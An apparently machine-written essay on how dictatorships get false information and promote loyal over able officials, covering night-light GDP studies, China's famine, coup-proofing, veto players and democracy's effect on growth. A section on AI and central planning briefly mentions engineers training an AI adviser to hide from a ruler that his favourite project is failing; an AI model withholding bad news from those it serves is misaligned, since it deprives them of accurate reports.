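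A ruler who always has troops on the streets may be safe from rebellion and still not know whether his clinics have medicine. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Putkaradze, 2024) models how this kind of ignorance affects policy. The ruler corrects his policies using his advisers' reports. Putkaradze assumes that the advisers' deception never shrinks, because one who became honest would have to explain why things had suddenly got worse. In the model, the ruler governs well for a few months to a year, and then results worsen over many years while he still believes things are going fairly well. Putkaradze matched the model to Soviet grain output from 1928 to 1940, but the decline follows largely from the assumption about deception, which may not hold, since a new minister who can blame his predecessor has good reason to reveal old lies.

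### Official growth and the lights at night

Economic statistics allow researchers to measure false reporting across many countries at once. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares official growth with satellite measurements of each country's brightness at night. Night-time light is a rough guide to economic activity, but it is much harder to fake than reported GDP. Martinez tested whether the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. Because the test compares changes within each country, it isn't biased by countries that are always dark for their level of income.

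Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so a true growth rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. The estimate used data from 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, along with ratings of how free each country was from Freedom House, an American research organisation.

Martinez found that differences in economic structure and level of development, which might make growth in autocracies produce less light, did not explain the gap. The pattern of the gap is better evidence that autocracies exaggerate their growth. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez found the gap in government spending and investment, which states report themselves, but not in exports and imports, which their trading partners also record. It was larger in years of weak growth and in the year before an election. Among poor countries that had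 qualified for international aid, it appeared only once they became too rich to qualify, when looking poor no longer had any advantage. It was also larger under civilian dictators than under generals or kings, and in countries that had had a communist regime.

Democracies falsify statistics too. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* cites Greek government debt in 2009 and Argentine inflation in 2014. But a newspaper, a court or an opposition party can expose the lie more easily in a democracy.

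These figures mostly measure what governments tell the world, and a ruler may privately have better ones. Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he followed electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because he did not trust his own province's GDP figures. But a ruler who demands flattering numbers for the public also teaches his statisticians which results he wants. The Soviet government executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because it did not like their results.

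### The Great Leap Forward famine

In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly raise China's farm and factory output. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961. Frightened officials hid the truth about the harvests, and the government was also too slow to learn it.

The fear went back to 1957, when Mao invited criticism of the party, received much more than he expected, and had nearly half a million people punished as "rightists". Many were local officials, and criticising the state's grain policy was one of the main grounds for the charge. The next year, the officials who remained competed to report impossibly large harvests. Their reports overstated national grain output by 88% in 1958 and 59% in 1959. The state claimed most of any surplus, so officials who had invented one still had to hand over grain. They accused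 farmers of hiding it and ransacked their homes.

*The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) tests the effect of this fear by comparing about 1,400 counties. Where the purge had claimed more victims, officials exaggerated harvests more and took more grain, and more people died. Death rates in heavily and lightly purged counties had followed similar paths before 1957, which makes it more likely that the purge caused the later difference. The paper estimates that an increase from 55 purge victims in a county to 226 raised the death rate in a famine year from 26 to 28 per thousand. The normal rate was 10 to 13 per thousand, so differences in the purge explain only a small part of the disaster. But comparing counties cannot detect the effect of fear that was equally strong everywhere.

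Ambition may have mattered as well. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces whose leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee with those whose leaders were alternate members, who had more to gain from a promotion. It reported that the alternates took more excess grain and that rank alone explained 16.83% of the excess death rate. That figure is not safe to use, because in 2023 the editors of the American Political Science Review, which had published the article, warned that errors may make its core findings unreliable, and the original data are unavailable. A follow-up, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014), found an especially large difference between officials just above and just below the line separating the two ranks, so ambition may still have played a role even if the original estimate is wrong.

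Honest reports might still have come too late. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside had about 2,329 calories per person per day, more than the 1,871 they estimate a population needed to do heavy labour and raise healthy children. On these figures, people starved because the grain was in the wrong places. Across the 19 provinces they studied, death rates during the famine were higher where farms were more productive, which was not true in other years.

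They blame quotas that the government set before the harvest. Checking how much a region had grown often took more than a year, so the quotas rested on figures from two or more years earlier. About seven men made nearly all the decisions, and Mao had cut their meetings from twice a week to six times a year. Meng and her co-authors illustrate the effect with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food to survive:

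| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 |
| Quota, fixed in advance | 106 | 29 |
| Left in a normal year | 144 | 141 |
| Harvest after a 20% fall | 200 | 136 |
| Left after a 20% fall | 94 | 107 |

Region A grows more food than region B but starves, because it loses more grain when both harvests fall by the same percentage, and its quota does not change. The city still gets 134 tons. If the planners had known about the poor harvest, they could have saved region A by taking six tons less. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32–43% of the deaths. However, the amount of food left in the countryside is uncertain. He and Wu find that the average county kept less than 165 kilograms of grain per person in the famine years, or roughly 1,600 calories a day.

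The rigid quotas were meant to discourage false reports. Local officials sometimes reported too little grain so they could keep the rest, and sometimes too much to win promotion. A quota that ignores this year's report gives them less reason to lie in it, but it also leaves the government unable to respond when an official truthfully reports a disaster. Distrust therefore made it harder to collect even the local knowledge that officials were willing to share.

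Some accurate information did reach the top. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned the other leaders about the danger of famine. Mao dismissed him, and that autumn the state took a larger share of the harvest than it had the year before. The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960. In 1961 it ended the famine by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside, running down 30 million tons of reserves and importing more. It therefore could have saved many people earlier.

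The economist Amartya Sen argued that democracies with a free press avoid such famines because a government that ignored reports of one could not win the next election. India has had no famine of this size since independence, though Sen stressed that ordinary malnutrition continued to kill many people there.

### How autocracies try to get honest reports

A ruler can look for people who have their own reasons to tell him the truth. Villagers whose party secretary has stolen their land want officials in the capital to know about it, and China has offices that receive petitions about such abuses. But superiors have often given lower performance ratings to local officials whose residents petition Beijing, so some local officials have sent people to intercept petitioners on the way.

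Martin Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) argues that communist regimes lasted as long as they did partly because they built confidential channels for learning about popular discontent. They read citizens' complaints, collected reports from the secret police, and had journalists write bulletins that only senior officials could see. Confidentiality lets the ruler learn that people are angry without letting them find out that others are angry too, which matters if, as Kuran argued, each of them is waiting for others to speak first. But people complain only while they expect an answer. Dimitrov found that complaints in communist Bulgaria fell in the 1980s as people lost faith in the system, so a drop in complaints could be a bad sign for the regime.

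Partly free media can also inform the ruler. In Peter Lorentzen's model in *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014), the government lets journalists expose corrupt local officials, which improves local government, but allows fewer of these stories when public discontent is high. Too many at once would show readers how widespread the problems were. The government therefore gets less help from journalists when it has most to worry about. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin (2009) found that autocracies with little oil tend to allow freer media. They argue that a ruler who cannot rely on oil revenue needs a productive economy, and therefore competent officials.

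These methods work best for bad news about people far below the ruler. A petition about a dishonest village secretary gives the ruler someone to punish and lets him appear just. News that his own policy has failed threatens him, and Peng's fate showed other officials what could happen to whoever delivered it. Even good information does not guarantee that a regime will survive. East Germany's secret police had one of the most extensive networks of informers in history and reported widespread discontent in 1989, but the regime still fell.

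### Could AI make central planning work?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that AI could turn the main weakness of twentieth-century dictatorships into an advantage. These dictatorships tried to gather information in one place but could not process it all, so countries that spread decisions among many people and firms did better. AI can process enormous amounts of information centrally, and it learns better from more data. A government that forced everyone to hand over their DNA and medical records, for example, might overtake countries in medical research if they protect privacy.

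More computing helps with the calculation. The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued, in an essay published in 1967 after his death, that a computer could solve the equations of a planned economy in less than a second. That was far too optimistic for the machines of his day, but Soviet planners who set targets by adding to last year's results would have gained a great deal from modern software. Large retailers now use such software to plan deliveries to thousands of shops. But they can look up what their suppliers and competitors charge, while a planner who has abolished markets has no market prices to consult.

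Computers also help with collecting facts, which was Hayek's real concern. A booking system records which ship has empty space, and a machine can signal that it is idle. Ticket sales and cameras could show a ministry both the empty bus and the crowded stop. Satellite data can provide a harvest estimate within weeks, so a government that wanted to adjust its grain quotas would no longer have to wait a year. Machine learning captures some skills that people cannot explain, by learning from examples of their work. The part of Hayek's problem that comes from slow communication and unrecorded facts is therefore much smaller than it was in 1945 and is still shrinking.

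Knowledge that nobody has yet is much harder to collect. Records show what people chose from the options they had, but they are a poor guide to how many people would buy a product no one has made, or what a factory could achieve if somebody reorganised it. In a market, rival firms find out by trying, and the ones that guess wrong lose money. Planners could run experiments too, and AI would improve their guesses. But they would have to let people try ideas the planners thought were bad, and to close the failures afterwards, which the Soviet state rarely did. People and firms would also use AI, so the economy planners had to predict would change faster than the one Hayek described.

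Computing does not remove the reasons to lie. If a planner gives more electricity to factories whose machines look busy, managers will run them empty. Software that learns from false reports will repeat them, and censorship leaves it with fewer honest statements to learn from. AI can get around some of this by using data that is hard to fake, such as satellite images, or that people do not think to hide, such as where they travel. In a model by Gehlbach and others, a ruler who secretly knew whether he was popular could mobilise only when he needed to. Better surveillance might therefore solve much of the dictator's dilemma, at least as it concerns holding power. An AI adviser also has no career to protect, but the engineers who train it do, and they may train it not to tell the ruler that his favourite project is failing.

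Harari's medical example shows that a dictatorship can have an advantage in compelling people to hand over data, but large collections of data do not require a dictatorship. UK Biobank holds genetic and health information from half a million volunteers, and researchers around the world use it. AI would probably make central planning work better than it did in the Soviet Union, especially in industries such as electricity and railways, where the products are standard and sensors can measure them. For Harari's claim to hold, the planners would also have to outperform an economy whose separate firms had the same AI and could act on what they knew without asking permission. No country has tried this, and nothing in the record of the older planned economies suggests that faster computers alone would be enough.

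## Why dictators promote the loyal over the able

Many dictators surround themselves with mediocre officials, even when their orders are being diluted and their information is bad. Abler officials could help by adapting orders to local conditions and spotting false reports. Nepotism and bad judgment explain some of these appointments. But Egorov and Sonin, in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, showed that even a clear-headed ruler may prefer the weaker candidate. He faces a loyalty–competence trade-off, because an able deputy is also better at judging when betrayal would benefit him.

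### When a deputy will sell out his ruler

In the simplest version of the model, the ruler faces a plot and relies on a deputy to tell him how strong it is. A weak plot would fail anyway, so mobilising against it wastes money. A strong plot succeeds only if the deputy changes sides. The deputy always recognises a strong plot, but he recognises a weak one only with probability *λ*, which measures his competence. Otherwise he mistakes it for a strong one.

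The plotters offer the deputy a bribe *b*. If he takes it and the plot is strong, he keeps the money, since a fallen ruler cannot punish anyone. If the plot turns out to be weak, the ruler survives and punishes him, which costs him *c*. When a share *θ* of plots are weak, a deputy who thinks he is looking at a strong one will take the bribe if

b > c(1 − λ)θ / (1 − θ)

Suppose 80% of plots are weak and the punishment costs the deputy 100.

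| Chance that the deputy recognises a weak plot | Chance that a plot he thinks is strong really is | Bribe above which he betrays |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 200 |
| 75% | 50% | 100 |
| 90% | 71% | 40 |

If the plotters offer 150, the least able deputy refuses because the risk of joining a hopeless plot is too great. The ablest deputy accepts unless the ruler pays him about 79 to stay loyal.

Whether a ruler should accept a less able deputy depends on how bad losing power would be for him. Suppose the bribe is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 400. The ruler loses power in 18% of plots with the ablest deputy and 10% with the least able. But with the least able deputy he mobilises in 30% of plots, often unnecessarily, compared with about 3% with the ablest. He is better off with the least able deputy if losing power would be more than 3.4 times as bad as mobilising. If 40% of plots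 were strong instead of 20%, this threshold would fall to 1.9. Rulers who have dangerous enemies and would fare badly out of office therefore have the most reason to choose less able deputies, though a ruler who also needs his deputy to run the economy has a reason to choose someone abler.

The ruler faces this problem because the people whose skills he needs have interests of their own, which makes replacing them with AI appealing.

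Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, reached a similar result by considering what happens to subordinates after the ruler falls. An able finance minister has little reason to take risks for the ruler because he can expect the next government to want him too, whereas a mediocre minister may never get such a job again. In Zakharov's model, rulers who care most about economic results hire abler people and fall sooner, while rulers who put more weight on the future hire worse people. The economist Mancur Olson had argued that a dictator who expects to rule for decades will look after the economy because his own income depends on it. If Zakharov is right, a long-serving dictator may want the country to prosper but still appoint people who lack the ability to make that happen.

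By contrast, R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev (2015) argued that a ruler always does better to hire skilled guardians and limit their resources, and that he would hire incompetent ones only by mistake. The models depend on quantities that are very hard to measure, such as the bribe a minister would accept, so the evidence comes mostly from looking at who gets which job.

### Who joined Argentina's secret police

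Scharpf and Gläßel, in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (2019), studied Intelligence Battalion 601, the army unit at the centre of the kidnapping and killing of alleged subversives in Argentina between 1975 and 1983. They had the records of all 4,287 officers who graduated from the army's academy between 1947 and 1975, of whom 152 served in the battalion. An otherwise average infantry officer from the top of his class had a 2.5% chance of serving in it, compared with 9% for one from the bottom.

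Their explanation covers the officers' motives as well as the junta's. The Argentine army forced out officers repeatedly passed over for promotion, and officers with poor grades rarely got into the advanced courses that led to senior posts. Secret police work was unpleasant enough that officers with better prospects avoided it, so weaker officers could stand out by doing it. Officers who served in the battalion stayed in the army an average of 16 months longer than officers from the same year with similar grades, and retired at higher ranks. The battalion's leaders also tended to put the weakest graduates in the department that carried out the kidnappings.

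Grades explain only a little of who joined, since about nine in ten of the worst graduates did not. The study also does not show that weak officers would have stood by the junta in a crisis. Gläßel and Scharpf's later book, which draws on the careers of 15,000 Argentine officers, suggests that many would not have. The University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026) reports that they found stalled careers pushed some officers into repression and others into coups. A ruler who promotes weak officers may therefore have to keep promoting them.

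### Armies arranged to prevent coups

Coup-proofing means arranging an army so that it cannot overthrow the ruler. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, describes how it changes four things that every army does:

| | Army arranged to win wars | Army arranged to prevent coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | For skill in battle or exercises | For loyalty, with proven commanders sometimes pushed out |
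| Training | Frequent and realistic, with large units | Restricted, especially near the capital |
| Command | Officers in the field make many decisions | The capital decides even small matters and rotates officers often |
| Information | Units share what they know | Officers have little contact across units, and informers watch them |

An officer who can win battles might also be able to stage a coup, and a large exercise near the capital gives him an excuse to move tanks there. Rulers accept a weaker army because a coup can remove them overnight, while most wars leave some time to adapt. Stalin expelled more than 30,000 officers in 1937 and 1938, and three of his five marshals died in the purge. Talmadge notes that Stalin moved back towards normal military practice as the Second World War went on and Germany became the greatest threat to his rule.

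Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, found that Saddam Hussein came to see the threat differently during the war with Iran in the 1980s and changed his policies in all four areas, after which his army fought much better. It was ineffective again in 1991 and 2003, which Talmadge attributes partly to further changes in the same policies. The improvement is more convincing evidence than the later failures, because the ruler and the enemy stayed the same. The later wars were against US-led coalitions that would probably have beaten even a well-run Iraqi army.

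*Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* (Narang and Talmadge, 2018) found that, across many wars, states that coup-proofed their armies were substantially less likely to win, even after allowing for regime type and material strength. Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* reports that armies that excluded officers on grounds other than merit were about three times as likely to lose. Political indoctrination made no significant difference. That fits Talmadge's comparison of the two Vietnams. North Vietnam's communist party interfered constantly in the army but had little fear of a coup, so it could promote good officers and train them properly. South Vietnam's leaders had more to fear from their own generals.

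Coup-proofing does help rulers hold power. Research that Powell (2017) reviews finds that setting up rival forces to watch each other makes coups less likely and weakens the army. Erica De Bruin, whom Talmadge cites, found that such forces cause more coup attempts to fail but do not reduce the number of attempts.

A competent army can also fail to protect a ruler, even if it never stages a coup. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that dictators fear able soldiers mainly because such soldiers often keep their jobs under the next government, and so may not defend the ruler against mass protests. A competent army has a strong reason to save the ruler only when a radical movement threatens the whole elite, including officers.

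### Rival secret police

A ruler who splits his police to prevent a coup makes them worse at dealing with the public. Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016) that no dictator can defend himself fully against both coups and mass unrest. A dictator who wants to prevent coups needs several competing services, each recruited from a narrow group he trusts, so that none can seize power alone. Unrest is easier to control with a single service that recruits widely and keeps its information in one place. Dictators choose based on which danger looks greater when they take power.

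Divided security services are worse at identifying opponents. An officer who cannot tell which of fifty students printed a leaflet may beat all fifty, and if his service competes with others for the ruler's favour, he has a further reason to look tough. A unified service can watch the students and arrest only the one responsible. Greitens traces this pattern in Taiwan and the Philippines. Chiang Kai-shek's government in Taiwan unified its services in the early 1950s, and violence fell markedly. Ferdinand Marcos divided the Philippine services, and violence grew under martial law. Taiwan's government had already killed or jailed many of its opponents before it reorganised, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. If Greitens is right, though, a drop in killings may mean that a dictatorship has become better at controlling people.

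### Nazi Germany's competing offices

In the mid-1930s Germany's Foreign Ministry had to compete with a Nazi party office under Alfred Rosenberg and a separate bureau under Joachim von Ribbentrop, who bypassed the diplomats to negotiate a naval treaty with Britain. When the army was short of men in 1942, the air force commander Hermann Göring did not want to hand over his spare airmen, so he persuaded Hitler to let him form about twenty infantry divisions of his own. Most of their officers knew nothing about infantry fighting, and many of the divisions collapsed in battle.

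Democratic Britain concentrated its codebreakers in one organisation, based at Bletchley Park, while Nazi Germany had at least six, including separate ones for the army, navy and air force, and one under Göring that also tapped telephones inside Germany. These organisations competed for mathematicians and often worked on the same problems without telling one another. The German navy's team still read British convoy messages for long periods. But for most of the war no single office was responsible for the security of all German ciphers, and Germany never established that the British were reading its Enigma messages. Democracies had such rivalries too. The American army and navy once settled theirs by decoding Japanese diplomatic messages on alternate days.

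Historians disagree about whether Hitler created these overlaps to keep his lieutenants weak or just disliked settling their quarrels. Ian Kershaw argued that the rivalry also drove policy forward. Hitler gave few detailed orders, so ambitious officials tried to guess what he wanted and do it before their rivals did. In 1934 one of them called this "working towards the Führer". For example, Philipp Bouhler ran a minor office that handled Hitler's private correspondence. When it received a father's request to have his disabled baby killed, Bouhler used the case to gain control of a programme that murdered about 70,000 patients by August 1941. The economists Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe (1986) argued that such competition made the Nazi bureaucracy more effective at mass murder, because officials expected rewards for initiative.

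Both accounts can be true because the tasks differed. Bouhler's office could act without much help from its rivals, but the codebreakers needed to share what they knew. Guessing at a leader's wishes can also produce contradictory results. Hitler told the party bosses of two regions annexed from Poland to make the regions German within ten years and said he would not ask about their methods. Arthur Greiser deported Poles in huge numbers, while his neighbour Albert Forster reclassified many of them as Germans. Greiser complained to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, that Forster was cheating.

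### Promotion in party regimes and democracies

Ruling parties are harder to overthrow than lone rulers. A rival can take over a personalist regime by removing one man and perhaps his inner circle, but a general who arrested a party's leader would still have to deal with the party. Talmadge argues that some single-party states are therefore about as safe from coups as stable democracies and can risk having good officers. She cites the communist Chinese army's victories in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962.

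China's party also seems to reward some civilian officials for results. Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim (2015) found that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted, but mainly if they had once worked alongside one of the country's top leaders. This roughly fits the trade-off, since a leader takes less risk in promoting an able official he already trusts. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) looked at rank within the party's Central Committee and found that personal ties, education and tax collection helped officials rise, but economic growth did not. Performance may count for less near the top, where an able rival would be more dangerous.

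The advantage of party rule can also disappear when one man dominates the party. Egorov and Sonin cite Bai and Zhou (2019), who show that Mao's Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, replaced the most competent members of the elite with mediocre people. They also cite Mattingly's (2022) study of 12,000 Chinese military appointments, which found that politically loyal officers did better, and officers with combat experience worse, when leaders' worries shifted from foreign threats to domestic ones.

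Elected leaders appoint loyalists too. An American president fills about 4,000 posts. David Lewis (2007) found that federal programmes run by political appointees got lower management ratings than those run by career officials. Michael Brown, who led the federal emergency agency when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005 and resigned two weeks later, had spent most of the previous decade at an association for Arabian horses. Scharpf argues in University Post's *What do PhD students and ICE agents have in common* that the American immigration agency ICE now attracts people whose careers have stalled, as Argentina's Battalion 601 did. His data cover only Argentina, so they cannot test this analogy.

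But an elected leader has less reason to fear able people. A prime minister who loses her job to her cleverest colleague can expect to leave office with a pension, so she is much closer to the point in Egorov and Sonin's model where the abler deputy is the better choice.

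## What happens when no one can overrule the ruler

Able and honest ministers cannot prevent a disastrous decision if the ruler is free to ignore them. In September 1987 Ne Win, who had ruled Burma since 1962, cancelled the country's 25, 35 and 75 kyat banknotes without warning or compensation, and many families lost most of their savings. He then issued notes worth 45 and 90 kyat, reportedly because he thought nine was a lucky number. His nationalisation of most of the economy in the 1960s did more damage. Burma, which had been one of the world's leading rice exporters, fell far behind its neighbours, but he kept the policy until he resigned in 1988.

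Political scientists use the term "veto player" for anyone whose agreement a decision needs, such as a constitutional court, an upper house or a coalition partner. Veto players can stop a bad policy before it starts, and elections let people end one already under way by removing the leader responsible. A dictator who faces neither can act faster than an elected government, but his mistakes should be larger and last longer.

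Elected leaders sometimes avoid vetoes too. In November 2016 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, cancelled notes that made up 86% of the country's cash, with about four hours' warning. Indians could deposit the old notes in a bank, so most kept their savings, but the shortage of cash disrupted trade for months. Voters re-elected him in 2019.

### Why results should vary more

Suppose a ruler proposes a reform that will either add three percentage points to yearly growth or subtract three. If nobody can stop him, the reform takes effect either way. Now suppose a council can veto the reform, and it lets through 80% of good reforms and 20% of bad ones. When it blocks a reform, growth stays the same.

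| Share of the ruler's reforms that are good | Average effect, no veto | Average effect, with veto | Spread, no veto | Spread, with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +0.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 80% | +1.8 | +1.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 90% | +2.4 | +2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

(The spread is the standard deviation, in percentage points.)

The veto narrows the spread of results in every row, but it raises the average only if the council is right more often than the ruler, so a brilliant ruler does better without it. We should therefore be more confident that unchecked rulers produce a wide range of results than that they do worse on average.

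The harm from a mistake also depends on how long it lasts. If a bad policy cuts growth from 3% a year to 1%, and a new government drops it after four years, income ends up 7.5% lower than it would have been. If the policy lasts twenty years, income ends up 32% lower. The power to remove leaders should help end bad policies sooner. Vetoes don't help much, because a chamber that can block a harmful law can also block its repeal.

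### Growth after a leader's death

A leader's effect on economic growth is hard to measure because leaders often lose office when the economy is doing badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They found 57 usable cases between 1945 and 2000 in a dataset of 130 countries. For each one, they compared growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, and tested whether the change was unusual for that country.

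Jones and Olken found that economic growth often changed after an autocrat died. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and then grew by 2.4% a year. They estimate that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average (better than about five in six) adds 2.1 percentage points to yearly growth. The effect was strongest where the autocrat faced no parties or legislature. They detected no effect in democracies. Across all 57 deaths, the average change in growth was almost zero, because some successors did better and others did worse.

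The veto argument predicts this pattern, but the sample is small. Only about 22 of the leaders governed democracies, too few to rule out a moderate effect there. A new leader may also change the regime itself. Machel's successor, for example, made peace with the rebels and introduced multi-party elections, so the recovery did not come purely from replacing one autocrat with another.

Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, tested the prediction more directly, using data on more than 180 states going back as far as 1789. Growth varied more among autocracies than among democracies, over both short and long periods. Some of that extra variation probably has other causes, since many autocracies depend on oil, whose price swings widely, and many have poor statistics. Jones and Olken's result is less exposed to this problem because they compared the change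 in growth around each leader's death with the same country's usual fluctuations.

If vetoes are what matter, dictators whose colleagues can restrain them should do better than dictators who rule alone. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) tests this using eight sets of GDP figures, eight ways of classifying autocracies and six measures of how personal a ruler's power is. Where autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in personalist regimes, which had some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. The paper found no clear difference in growth between more institutionalised dictatorships and democracies. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, whether a penalty appears at all depends on how personalism is measured.

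### Does democracy make countries richer?

Between 1960 and 2010, average income per head was $8,149 in democracies and $2,074 in other countries. That gap is weak evidence of democracy's effect on income, because rich countries also tend to have better schools, older states and different histories. Comparing a country's income before and after it becomes democratic can also mislead, because countries often become democratic during a slump, and the recovery then looks like a benefit of democracy.

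Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, tried to deal with both problems. Their data covered 175 countries and included 122 transitions to democracy and 71 away from it. They compared countries that changed with countries that had not, after allowing for each country's lasting characteristics and its income over the previous four years. They found that 25 years after a lasting transition to democracy, income per head was about 20% higher than it would otherwise have been, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Two other methods gave similar results.

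The main objection is that their method assumes countries would otherwise have followed parallel paths. Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, reanalysed the same data for the 148 countries with at least 24 years of figures. The original method still gave a long-run gain of about 21%. When they let countries follow different trends, the estimate fell to between 4% and 6% and was statistically insignificant or only marginally significant.

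Other reanalyses also give smaller or unstable figures. *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness* (Eberhardt, 2022) let the effect of democracy differ between countries and found an average long-run gain of 10%. VoxEU's *Revisiting the causal effect of democracy on long-run development* explains that results also depend heavily on which countries and years are included. Restricting one of the original methods to countries with complete data raises the estimated gain to an implausible figure of almost 180%.

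Democracy's effect on income is hard to measure partly because there are not many countries. *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?* (Doucette 2024) measured how large an effect has to be before the usual methods can find it. Doucette randomly paired one country's income history with another's political history to remove any real connection, then added a made-up benefit of democracy and checked how often the standard test detected it. The benefit had to be about 16% to have an 80% chance of detection. If the true figure is 5% or 10%, most studies will miss it, and those that find it will tend to exaggerate it. So the original 20% is probably too high, but Pesaran and Smith's result does not show that democracy has no effect.

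Democracy may also get credit for changes that happen alongside it. Countries often change their foreign allies when they democratise, and *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) finds that this overlaps with much of the early gain in growth, while a separate benefit of democracy emerges more slowly. The Living Library's *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth* describes an Inter-American Development Bank paper based on a survey of 165 country experts about why each transition happened. Growth did not improve after transitions with causes other than economic turmoil.

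*Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita, 2021) finds that a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy, about the difference between Mexico and Denmark, cut economic growth by 2.2 percentage points a year between 2001 and 2019. Satellite data on night-time light gave a similar result, so false statistics don't explain the finding. Narita found no such effect in the 1980s and 1990s, and blames populism and protectionism for weakening trade and investment in democracies since then.

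The size of this effect is hard to believe. China and the United States are three standard deviations apart on Narita's scale, which implies that democracy lowered US growth by 6.6 percentage points a year relative to China's. That is nearly the whole difference between their growth rates, so almost none of it is left to be explained by China starting much poorer and being able to copy existing technology. The method is also open to doubt. It relies on historical facts that shaped today's governments, such as how many European settlers died of disease in each colony. These facts isolate the effect of democracy only if they affect growth in no other way. But earlier economists used settler deaths to study property rights, which could affect growth in both democracies and dictatorships.

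All the before-and-after estimates are also limited because they measure democracy's effect only in countries that changed regime. In Pesaran and Smith's sample, 75 of the 148 countries never did. China is one of these, so the estimates give little idea of how it would have fared as a democracy. Comparing pairs of similar countries can help a little. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) compares Benin and Togo, two West African neighbours with similar incomes until 1990. Benin then began to democratise, and its income rose well above Togo's. But Togo's ruler stayed in power through a long general strike and violent unrest, so the gap partly reflects the damage from the struggle over democracy.

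*Democracy in Decline* finds that countries that lose democracy are 4–6% poorer after two decades. Most of the loss came with the end of free and fair elections, while weaker courts mattered much less. If that is right, the power to remove a leader does more for the economy than the power to block his decisions.

### Famine, ordinary deaths and capable states

Most of the evidence fits Amartya Sen's claim that democracies with a free press avoid major famines, but some cases fit less well. Sudan had an elected government in 1988, when famine killed perhaps 250,000 people in the south during a civil war. Voting had not taken place in much of the south, so the government had little to fear from the people who were starving. Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 also had elected governments when food crises killed people, though far fewer. Sen's claim also does not cover dictatorships that avoid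 famine, as most do.

Sen himself made a comparison that favours China's dictatorship. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze noted that India's yearly death rate was 12 per thousand, against 7 in China. At China's rate, about 3.9 million fewer Indians would have died each year. By that reckoning, India had as many excess deaths every eight years as China had in its great famine. The Communist Party had caused the famine, but it had also built up basic health care faster than India's elected governments. The Indian state of Kerala achieved similar health to China's under elected governments, however, so dictatorship was not the only way to improve health.

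Partial democracies may be worse at running a state than either autocracies or full democracies. Hanna Bäck and Axel Hadenius (2008) compared levels of democracy with expert ratings of bureaucratic quality and corruption, and found a J-shaped curve. Strict autocracies had moderately capable states, partly democratic countries had the weakest, and full democracies had the strongest. They argue that autocrats can control officials from above, while in established democracies voters and newspapers control them from below. A country in transition may have lost control from above before gaining control from below. Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) report in *The Political U* that such hybrid regimes also have an economic cost.

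The direction of causation is uncertain. A state that can already collect taxes and run honest elections is more likely to become a stable democracy, so some of the capable democracies on the curve may have been capable before they became democracies. The experts who rate bureaucracies may also be more generous to rich countries.

### China, Singapore and the case for autocracy

China's growth since 1978 is one of the greatest economic successes in history, even after adjusting heavily for exaggerated official figures. China opened its first high-speed line between cities in 2008, the year Californians voted to fund one from San Francisco to Los Angeles. China now has more than 45,000 kilometres of high-speed track, and the Californian line has yet to carry a passenger. A government that can take land and ignore lawsuits has a real advantage in projects like this. But Spain, which has elections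 and independent courts, has built the longest high-speed network in Europe, and did it cheaply, so the advantage over democracies in general is smaller than the comparison with California suggests.

China did best when its leaders were more constrained than Mao had been. Senior officials who had suffered under him introduced retirement ages and presidential term limits, and shared decisions more widely. They also tried reforms in a few places first. Shenzhen became a special economic zone in 1980, and if its experiment with foreign investment had failed, the damage would have been local. An autocracy can therefore limit its mistakes without giving anyone a veto, as long as the ruler is willing to learn from local trials. Xi Jinping had the presidential term limit removed in 2018. Noahpinion's *Authoritarians are not governing effectively*, written in 2022, blames him for a series of damaging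 errors, including cracking down on technology companies and keeping zero-COVID for too long. Growth would have slowed anyway as China became richer, so it is hard to say how much of the slowdown these decisions caused.

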